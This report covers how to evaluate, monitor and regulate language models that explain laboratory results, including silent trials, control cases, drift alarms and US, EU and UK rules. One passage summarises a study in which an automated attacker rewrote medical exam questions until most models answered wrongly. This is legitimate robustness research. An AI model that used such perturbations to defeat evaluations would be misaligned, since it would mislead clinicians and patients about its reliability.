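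The dangerous errors were also concentrated in a few questions. When the models had only the question, between 18 and 33 of the 34 chose a high-risk answer to each of the 15 worst questions. A test set without such questions would make every model look safe, and using one model to check another would catch few of these errors. When Wind and colleagues took majority votes among three models, all three picked the same wrong answer on 5.9% of questions.

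Familiar questions can also make a model look more capable than it is. Pan and colleagues started with MedQA, a well-known set of medical exam questions on which the median model scored 86%. They took 100 questions that each model had answered correctly and let their automated attacker alter them for up to five rounds, for example by inverting the question. The models then got 94% wrong. Even the most resistant, OpenAI's o4-mini, got 69% wrong. When the researchers switched to HealthBench, a set of more realistic open-ended cases, GPT-4o dropped considerably in the ranking and the much smaller MedGemma moved up.

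Because the attacks were deliberate, we can infer little about ordinary use from the 94% figure. Given that result, though, a correct answer to one version of a case is poor evidence that the model will handle the next version.

Small changes to the prompt can improve one measure and worsen another. In the cancer study, all 30 models made worse decisions when given broad requests. Detailed checklists led to better decisions, but the answers contained more unsupported claims and met fewer safety requirements. A hospital that revises its prompt after testing therefore needs to test the system again.

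### Can another model mark the answers?

A hospital with thousands of drafts to mark will want a model to do some of the marking. The evidence suggests that this is reasonable for checking obvious content but risky for assessing clinical judgement.

Doshi had three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 3.5) check answers to 200 real patients' questions for six kinds of risky language. The graders came from different companies because models tend to favour answers from their own family. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was between 0.53 and 0.71 for doses, urgency, treatment instructions and warnings against combining drugs. It was 0.31 or lower for high-risk medicines and overconfident claims, the two categories that need clinical judgement. Overconfident claims include an unjustified "nothing to worry about", so the graders were least reliable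 on one of the worst mistakes a laboratory comment can contain.

These figures measure agreement among models, and three models can agree on a wrong mark. Comparisons with experts are more encouraging for some tasks. Pan and colleagues report that their automated system agreed closely with board-certified clinicians, and the grader that marked medical calculations step by step was also fairly reliable. But graders are poor at detecting omissions, as Fox and colleagues found with clinical notes.

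The choice of grader can decide whether a safety measure seems to work. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) tested prompts about whether a model has enough evidence to answer. The measured safety gain depended on which model graded the answers, so a developer could unintentionally pick the grader that shows the largest gain.

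Answers need to be graded for risk as well as checked for facts, because a comment can get every number right and still give dangerous advice. Doshi found almost no correlation (−0.07) between how risky an answer's language was and how often it failed a factual check. The correlation may be weak partly because both measures were automated and noisy, and because the answers came from small models.

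A hospital can measure its grader the same way as its reviewers, with planted errors. The result changes the earlier formula:

highest plausible failure rate = 3 ÷ (n × share of dangerous errors that the grader catches)

If the grader catches half of the dangerous errors, finding none in 3,000 drafts is only as strong as finding none in 1,500 drafts with a grader that catches them all. Specialists should read every draft that the grader marks as dangerous, plus a random sample of the rest.

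### From old records to a trial

A model that passes the test set should next run on a few months of the hospital's old panels. These contain messy details that invented variants lack, such as odd abbreviations, patients with six diseases and comments that contradict the flags. The hospital also knows what happened next, so if a repeat test showed that a high potassium result was false, specialists can check whether the draft warned of that possibility. But old records contain undetected errors, as Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad point out, and they can't show how people would use the drafts.

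The next step is silent running, also called a silent trial or shadow mode. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines it as testing a model prospectively, in the setting where it would be used, without affecting patients or the institution. For the metabolic panel, the model would draft a comment on every suitable report while clinicians wrote their own as usual, without seeing the drafts. With 200 panels a day, the hospital would collect 20,000 drafts in 100 days, the number it needs if its reviewers catch only a third of errors.

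Silent running tests the systems that carry data to and from the model, as well as the model itself. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of heart rhythm treatment, recommends recording missing data, delays, results for different patient groups, and how often the model is run on patients it wasn't designed for. In the laboratory, these patients might include children whose age is missing from the report, or dialysis patients, for whom a high creatinine is expected.

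*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British evaluation in which hospitals hid the software's output from radiologists and clinicians and reviewed it afterwards. The hospitals used the findings to choose settings and to prepare the safety case for DCB0160, a standard of England's National Health Service for organisations that introduce health software.

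Hospitals have little guidance on how to run silent trials well. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that researchers who reviewed silent trials around the world found huge differences in how teams ran them and what they measured. Knowing that a hospital ran a model silently for three months therefore gives little assurance unless the hospital also reports how many drafts specialists marked and what they counted as a failure.

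Silent running can't reveal automation bias or show what patients do with a comment, because nobody reads the drafts in time to act on them. A prospective trial can do both. *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing medical AI, describes such trials as measuring how a system changes clinicians' decisions, the timing of diagnosis, later tests and patients' outcomes. The hospital could randomly assign clinicians either to edit drafts or to write their own comments. The main outcome should be safety rather than time saved, measured, for example, by the share of patients with a worrying result who get a repeat test or an appointment in time.

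Even a large trial probably won't establish how often the rarest harms occur. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious harm from 1 to 2 in 1,000, the hospital would need about 23,500 patients in each group. The trial is better suited to testing whether reviewers catch planted errors and whether patients can say afterwards what they are supposed to do. Evidence about rare errors has to come mainly from the larger tests before the trial and from monitoring after it.

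### Running controls on a model

Laboratories already have a routine for instruments that can go wrong without warning. Staff validate an analyser, run it in parallel with the old method, test control samples every morning before the first patient's, and take it out of service if it behaves strangely. In *Who's Running QC on Artificial Intelligence?*, Raymond (2026), a pathologist, argues that hospitals should govern clinical AI the same way, but wrongly treat it as an information technology project. Raymond acknowledges that the comparison isn't perfect, because an analyser's wrong number is easier to question than a model's fluent wrong answer.

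**Control cases.** Every morning, the system would draft comments on a set of stored reports, and software would check them before any patient's report was processed. Researchers have proposed something similar for mSTOP, a program that predicts which lung cancer patients won't respond to immunotherapy. According to a summary by Omnicuris, a medical education company, the method takes fixed scenarios from the original validation study and compares the program's current inputs and outputs with the expected ones. The system's comments would vary in wording, so a laboratory would have to check their content, such as whether they include a required haemolysis warning.

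Daily controls are good at catching faults that affect many reports. If a fault affects 5% of reports, a set of 50 varied controls has a 92% chance of including at least one that the fault affects. If it affects 1 in 1,000, the chance is 5%, and running the same 50 every day may never reveal it. The laboratory should keep some controls the same so that results can be compared across days, and replace the others regularly.

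Researchers have already tried models on material from external quality assessment schemes, also called proficiency testing. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe a study that gave five models 177 proficiency-testing images of blood smears, urine and parasites. With a plain prompt, the best model correctly identified 78.5% of all the images and 92.0% of the urine images.

A scheme for assessing comments could send 20 panels of test results to every participating hospital and have specialists mark the drafts. The organiser shouldn't treat the most common answer as correct, because many hospitals may use the same underlying model and would then agree even when they were all wrong.

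**Drift alarms.** Laboratories also watch the running average of patients' results, because a sudden rise in everyone's sodium usually means that the analyser has shifted. A hospital could track its drafts in the same way. If 80 of the 1,000 drafts in a normal week advise the patient to contact a doctor promptly, the count would rarely fall below about 54 or rise above about 106 by chance, so a count outside that range should prompt an investigation. A drop to 60 would not set off the alarm in one week, but a running average would show it if it lasted.

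Other useful signals are the share of drafts that the automated checks hold and the amount of text that clinicians change. None of these signals proves that something is wrong. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad warn that patient averages also change with the season, referral patterns and the mix of inpatients and outpatients, and a new kidney clinic would legitimately raise the number of urgent comments.

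The hospital needs to rerun the full test set on each new model version, because the formula for failure rates applies only to the version that the hospital tested. The old version should stay in service until the new one passes. Retesting matters just as much after local changes. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad list new analysers, methods, reference intervals and report formats among the changes that can invalidate an earlier evaluation even when the model stays the same.

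A system that learns from its own use can distort both its training data and its evaluation. In one hospital system, the AI's output influenced how people classified cases, and those cases then became training data and affected how well the updated version appeared to perform. If a laboratory used its edited drafts as the standard for the next model, every error that clinicians had missed would count as correct. The laboratory should keep a set of reports that specialists have commented on without seeing a draft.

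Patients and clinicians need an easy way to report a comment that seems wrong, ideally a link next to the comment. The hospital also has to store the report, the model version, the draft and the clinician's edits. If someone discovers that the model misreads "haem ++", staff can then find every patient who received a comment on such a sample and correct the comment.

The hospital should set a stop rule before launch, defining what would make it switch the system off. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire models in practice, so there is no established rule to copy.

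At 200 comments a day, or about 50,000 a year, a system that only just meets the top claim in the example would send out five dangerous comments a year on average, so a single one shouldn't end the deployment for good. Such a system would send out ten or more in only about 3% of years, so ten in a year would be strong evidence that the claim is false. But staff won't find them all. If they find one in five, they should expect to find one a year, and finding four in a year would be enough to withdraw the system. Staff should still pause the system after a single confirmed case, or after a failed control on a dangerous result, until they know the cause. In the meantime, clinicians can write the comments themselves, as they did during the silent run.

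## What do regulators and professional bodies require?

In the United States, a hospital that built this safety case would largely be doing so by choice. Whether a regulator checks a model that explains laboratory results depends on who reads its output, what data it uses and what its maker says it is for. Public chatbots may fall outside most of the rules, even though usually no clinician checks their answers.

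### When US law treats software as a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA can infer that intention from advertising and design as well as from disclaimers, so OpenAI's statement that its health service is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" is evidence that the service isn't a device, but not proof.

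One of the medical device exemptions in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 covers software that displays laboratory results with general background information about the test. A portal that shows a potassium of 5.9 mmol/L next to a paragraph on what potassium does is therefore not a device. The exemption doesn't apply to software intended to interpret or analyse the results, such as the language models this report covers.

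Another exemption covers decision support for health professionals. The software has to meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern or signal from a similar source.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
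4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA revised its guidance on these criteria in January 2026. The agency counts a single, clinically meaningful laboratory result, such as a blood glucose, as medical information, but not the raw signal that an analyser converts into a result or the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor. A model that reads a finished blood count can therefore meet the first two criteria, but one that reads images of the blood cells can't.

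For the third criterion, the FDA considers whether software supports a professional's judgement or replaces it, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Under a more lenient policy since January, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for software that offers only one recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A draft that recommends only repeating a potassium test because the sample was haemolysed could benefit from this policy.

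The fourth criterion depends on what the clinician can see. A paragraph from a model would probably fail on its own but could pass if the screen also showed the original values, the laboratory's comments and the guideline behind the advice. Software that advises on urgent results, such as a potassium of 7.1, would be hard to fit into the exemption because the clinician may not have time to review this information.

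This criterion requires only that clinicians be able to check a recommendation. The physicians in Biro's simulation could correct every draft but missed about two-thirds of the faulty ones. A product can therefore qualify for the exemption even if clinician review, its main safeguard, works poorly.

Software for patients can't qualify, because the third criterion applies only to recommendations for health professionals. A chatbot for patients is still a device only if its maker intends a medical use, and the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk functions, such as helping patients to organise and track their health information. It remains unclear which chatbot functions count as devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's latest paper on the subject doesn't explain this.

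The following table applies these rules to the three uses of models. It is an interpretation, not a ruling by the FDA.

| Use | Likely position | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot interprets a patient's result | Not exempt, and a device if the company intends it for diagnosis or treatment | Giving only general information about the test |
| Model drafts an explanation for a clinician to edit | Probably exempt if the clinician can see the basis for it | Sending drafts automatically, or using them for urgent decisions |
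| Model drafts a comment for a laboratory specialist | Probably exempt if it uses finished results | Reading raw signals or images, or releasing comments that no specialist has read |

The same model can fall into more than one row. For example, Epic offers Art to clinicians and Emmie to patients, so the two assistants could have different legal statuses even if they gave the same explanation.

### A cleared device with a fixed protocol inside

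On 23 December 2025, the FDA cleared an UpDoc device that includes a language model (clearance number K253281). UpDoc used the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the device as using a model to talk to the patient and fixed rules, which always give the same output for the same input, to handle the clinical logic. A clinician supervises. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Both accounts could be right, since a company can have clearance for a device it isn't yet selling.

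A similar design could work for laboratory results. The model would collect a list of the 58-year-old man's medicines and supplements, and a protocol written by clinicians would classify a potassium of 7.1 as needing emergency care. Staff could test every branch of the protocol, which they can't do with a model's reasoning.

The model could still pass the wrong value or unit to the protocol, as happened with some of the medical calculators. It could also soften "go to hospital now" when rephrasing it, so the software should display urgent instructions exactly as clinicians wrote them. The clearance covers one narrow, supervised function, so it is little guide to whether the FDA would clear a model that explains any laboratory report in free text.

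### The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper

In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate devices that use generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content. The agency's page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy changes. It also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. Formal policy could be months or years away, according to Covington. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

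The paper suggests judging risk by how independently the software acts and by how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Independence ranges from giving general information, through directing someone towards an action, to acting under supervision or alone. According to Innolitics, advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care is high risk, even though the software provides only information.

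By these standards, explaining what creatinine measures would be low risk, and telling a patient that a potassium of 7.1 can wait would be high risk. The FDA would consider the second answer just as directive if the chatbot added "talk to your doctor." The agency would also consider how a conversation develops, because a chatbot might start by explaining creatinine and end by advising the patient to stop a medicine. It also regards unnecessary trips to the emergency department as a harm, so a chatbot couldn't get a good safety score by sending every patient there.

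Before release, a device would first go through benchmarking, or large-scale testing without patients. Innolitics lists ten elements, and a company would choose those that suit the device's use and risk. The examples from laboratory medicine are additions to the FDA's list.

| Element | Laboratory example |
|---|---|
| Recognising danger and escalating | Potassium of 7.1 |
| Staying within its intended scope | User pushes the model to change a prescription |
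| Expressing uncertainty and deferring to clinicians | Potassium from a haemolysed sample |
| Clinical knowledge | Different HbA1c limits for diagnosis and treatment |
| Gathering and analysing information | Asking about biotin before explaining a thyroid result |
| Quantities and measurements | Converting triglycerides to mg/dL |
| Communication | Patient can repeat what to do next |
| Robustness and reproducibility | Same report in 20 wordings |
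| Performance in different groups | Pregnant patients, or people with low literacy |
| Planning and using tools safely | Model notices that a calculator has failed |

The element on quantities includes unit conversions and implausible values, so testing for it could catch a sodium of 14 mmol/L or a vitamin D result in the wrong unit. But none of the ten elements is specifically about faulty samples. A potassium of 5.9 mmol/L caused by burst cells in the sample is a plausible value, so a company could test implausible values thoroughly and never test whether the model considers a faulty sample.

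The company would then confirm the results in a more realistic setting. The paper describes five ways to do this, in increasing order of rigour and patient exposure:

- testing on past patients' data
- silent running alongside normal care
- conversations with actors trained to play patients
- clinicians' judgements of the device's output on real cases
- a prospective clinical study

Not every device would need the last of these. The tests would cover the finished product as patients or clinicians use it, not just the underlying model. This is sensible given how much prompts and added documents affected the rate of high-risk errors in the radiology experiment by Wind and colleagues.

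The FDA is also considering what standard to compare open-ended answers with. One option is a panel of qualified clinicians, and another is a typical clinician in practice. The second would be difficult for laboratory results because nobody has a good estimate of how often clinicians misread them, so the company would have to measure that first.

### What the comments asked for

RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice. Patients, healthcare providers and device companies were among those who responded, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

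The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales but asks for clear criteria and worked examples. Without these, two companies could describe similar products differently and face different requirements. The Chamber also worries that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design around categories instead of reducing risk.

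The Chamber objects to the FDA's proposed term "competency" because the word suggests a general, human-like ability. It would rather have companies show how well a product performs specific tasks. That approach would suit the interpretation of laboratory results, because a model can be excellent at explaining terms but poor at noticing contaminated samples.

The most important disagreement for chatbots is whether software should count as riskier when patients use it. Arnold & Porter explains that the FDA is considering this because patients may be less able to judge whether an output is reliable. The Chamber argues that risk depends instead on the safeguards between the output and a clinical decision. In its example, a tool that provides information for a future appointment is less risky than one that recommends changing a medicine immediately.

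That distinction is reasonable, but it overlooks false reassurance. A patient who reads that a dangerous result is harmless may never see the clinician who would have caught the mistake. For laboratory results, it would be safer to treat software for patients as riskier unless the company shows that its safeguards work even when the patient does nothing.

Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports doubts about whether the FDA has authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. In the United States, states license doctors, while the FDA regulates products. Utah's medical board has objected to an AI system that renews prescriptions. Similar disputes seem likely as models do more of a doctor's work.

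### Can monitoring replace evidence before release?

The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release if a company monitors its device closely afterwards. The company could repeat the benchmarks regularly, have clinicians review a sample of real answers, and watch for gradual changes in performance.

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies prepare FDA submissions, strongly supports this trade. It argues that a study before release tests one version at one moment and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has a commercial interest in cheaper approval, but it is right about monitoring. For instance, no study before release can show what happens when the supplier of the underlying model later changes it without warning.

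Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. The FDA has said that later data could sometimes fill gaps in the evidence, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to allow this.

Monitoring finds a dangerous answer only after a patient has received it. Suppose a chatbot gives one dangerous answer per 1,000 reports, and clinicians review a random 1% of its answers. Even if they recognise every dangerous answer in their sample, the chatbot will give an average of 100 dangerous answers for each one they find. If they recognise only a third, the average will be 300. Testing the chatbot on 3,000 varied cases before release would have a 95% chance of exposing the fault without putting a patient at risk.

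Monitoring works better when reviewers focus on dangerous results. If they read every answer about a critical value, they could spot the first mistake quickly, though perhaps too late for that patient. Companies should therefore test before release for any serious failure common enough to appear in a feasible test. Monitoring is better suited to failures too rare for such a test and to problems caused by later changes.

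The FDA asked how manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and professional societies should divide the work of monitoring. According to its website, the College of American Pathologists (CAP), which accredits laboratories, argued in an earlier letter that monitoring must not place an undue burden on pathologists or other physicians. In another earlier consultation, the American Hospital Association urged the FDA to focus on higher-risk devices and to address shortages of infrastructure and resources, according to 24x7, a magazine about medical equipment. Both concerns are reasonable, but if hospitals and pathologists can't do the monitoring, the FDA has less reason to accept weaker evidence before release.

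### Who is responsible for a wrong explanation?

Provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The American Medical Association (AMA) calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation.

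The providers' argument is strong where only the company has the necessary information. A doctor can't inspect a model's training data and may not know when the company has changed the model. It is also unreasonable to treat a clinician's approval as the main safeguard, given the evidence that reviewers miss many errors.

But hospitals control some of the risk, because they choose how the model is set up and what information it receives. If a hospital's software drops the haemolysis comment before the report reaches the model, the company that made the model could not have prevented the resulting mistake.

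It can also be unclear who the developer is. Stanford built its own drafting tool on a Claude model. According to Covington, the approach in the discussion paper would require the maker of the finished device to evaluate it. A hospital that builds such a device could therefore be the developer. The FDA suggests that companies that make the underlying models could voluntarily file confidential information for device makers to use in their applications, but it acknowledges that these companies have "limited incentive to disclose" it.

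It would be fairest to hold each party responsible for what it controls. The model company should warn of changes, and the maker of the product should test it as sold. The hospital should answer for its own reference intervals, data connections and staffing, and the clinician for problems that were visible on the screen and that there was time to check. Contracts can set this out, although they can't take away a patient's right to sue.

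American courts, not the FDA's rules, determine who pays compensation, and they mostly apply state law. The FDA's 510(k) clearance generally doesn't prevent a patient from suing the manufacturer. A clinician who sends a wrong explanation can face a malpractice claim even if the software maker was also at fault.

### Do laboratory rules reach a chatbot?

In the United States, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), which the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) enforces, cover facilities that test human samples for health purposes. Under CLIA, a laboratory must check a test's performance before using it on patients, make reference intervals available, alert a clinician immediately to critical values and correct wrong reports.

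The accreditation rules of the College of American Pathologists (CAP) require the laboratory director to ensure that staff have validated or verified new tests, instruments and methods before using them on patients. CAP confirms that this includes AI algorithms. Many countries accredit medical laboratories using the international standard ISO 15189, which also covers computer systems, the automatic release of results and advice on interpreting them.

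Under these rules, a laboratory is responsible for any comments a model adds to its reports. A hospital's drafting tool is less likely to be covered, because clinicians often use it without the laboratory's involvement. A company that runs a public chatbot doesn't test samples, so CLIA generally doesn't apply to it, however many results the chatbot interprets.

Quest is a difficult case because it both tests the samples and runs the chat feature. A patient could reasonably see these as one service, but the chat takes place after Quest delivers the report, and the rules don't clearly address whether the chat is part of the laboratory's work.

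In February 2026, the Association for Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine (ADLM) asked for an update to CLIA that explicitly covers AI systems (ADLM, 2026). The update could clarify what laboratories must do with their own models, but it wouldn't apply to chatbot companies unless lawmakers also extended CLIA beyond facilities that test samples.

Another proposal, draft legislation described in ASCP's *ePolicy News* (2026), would reaffirm that CMS, not the FDA, oversees laboratory developed tests, which laboratories design and use themselves. A laboratory might argue that its own commenting model is part of such a test, but that argument would be weak if the model comments on results from many tests, most of them bought from manufacturers.

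According to CAP TODAY, CAP has recommended that any new federal requirements not duplicate existing ones or interfere with the practice of medicine. Duplication is a risk for a laboratory's own model, but the problem with a public chatbot is that almost no laboratory rules apply to it.

### Should laboratories govern clinical AI?

*Artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine* (2026), a policy brief ADLM published in July, argues that laboratories should play a much larger role, as "foundational governance and operational partners" for AI throughout healthcare. Laboratories already validate new methods, run controls, take part in external quality assessment and investigate errors. By contrast, hospitals often run AI tools through research groups, computing departments or vendors, and it may be unclear who is responsible for checking them. The brief recommends independent validation, monitoring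 after deployment, external quality assessment for AI, and better standards for exchanging laboratory data.

Many of the mistakes that models make support this argument, because they involve things laboratory staff know, such as which reference interval belongs to which method, why two D-dimer results in ng/mL may not be comparable, and what haemolysis does to potassium. If a hospital's computing department set up a model without their help, it would probably miss some of these mistakes.

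The argument is weaker for clinical reasoning and communication with patients. Laboratories are best at controlling measurements, but most of the model failures described earlier happen after measurement, when laboratories collect the least data. A laboratory may not know which medicines a patient takes, and it rarely finds out what the patient did after reading an explanation.

ADLM says its February position statement focuses on tools that use laboratory data for prediction or classification. A laboratory can check a predicted category against the right answer. A free-text explanation is harder to check because it can mislead a patient even when every number in it is correct.

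Staffing is another obstacle. ASCP reports that the AMA's House of Delegates adopted a policy in June calling for national action on the worsening shortage of laboratory professionals. CAP's concern about the burden of monitoring also conflicts with ADLM's wish for a larger role. ADLM represents the profession that would gain influence and funding from its proposal, and it asks in the brief for sustainable payment and investment in the workforce. These requests may be justified, but meeting them would make laboratory governance more expensive than reusing existing procedures.

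Laboratories should have authority over the parts they understand best, including reference intervals, units, sample warnings, critical values and daily control cases, and should be able to stop a model when it fails on any of these. Clinicians should judge the medical advice, and patients should help test whether the explanations make sense to them. This arrangement could work inside a hospital, but laboratories have no authority over public chatbots, which still need a regulator such as the FDA.

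### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU has no equivalent of the American exemption for decision support. Software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis. Medical software that relies mainly on laboratory data usually falls under the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR), and other medical software falls under the Medical Device Regulation. A notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices before sale, must assess all but the lowest-risk software. A drafting tool that would be exempt in the United States could therefore need outside approval in the EU, even if a doctor reviews every draft.

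A hospital that builds a diagnostic device for its own patients can avoid some of these requirements if it meets conditions set by the IVDR. For example, its laboratory must comply with ISO 15189 or relevant national rules, and the hospital can't sell the device or pass it on to another organisation. From the end of 2030, the hospital must also justify making its own device when a suitable one is on the market.

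The EU's AI Act adds duties for medical devices that use AI and need assessment by a notified body. It classifies them as high-risk and requires risk management, record-keeping, information for users and human oversight. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits and remain aware of automation bias. This requirement is more specific than asking a clinician to approve each draft, but awareness alone doesn't ensure that clinicians catch mistakes.

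These duties will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. The device regulations already apply, subject to transition periods for some older products. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed simplifying those regulations and applying the AI Act's high-risk rules less directly to medical devices.

EU liability law is changing sooner. A revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, so someone injured by defective software can seek compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. The injured person still has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, though courts can presume either of these in some technically complex cases.

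In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software with a medical purpose under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. These regulations are based on older EU law and let manufacturers of many lower-risk software products declare compliance themselves. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. In September 2025, the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

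England's National Health Service (NHS) comes closest to requiring the kind of safety case described for the metabolic panel. Manufacturers of health software must meet the standard DCB0129, and organisations that use the software must meet DCB0160. Both groups must identify hazards, reduce the risks and document their reasoning in a clinical safety case. The standards can apply even when the software isn't a medical device, so they could cover a tool that only drafts explanations. But they don't set a maximum rate of dangerous comments or protect a patient who pastes a report into a public chatbot.
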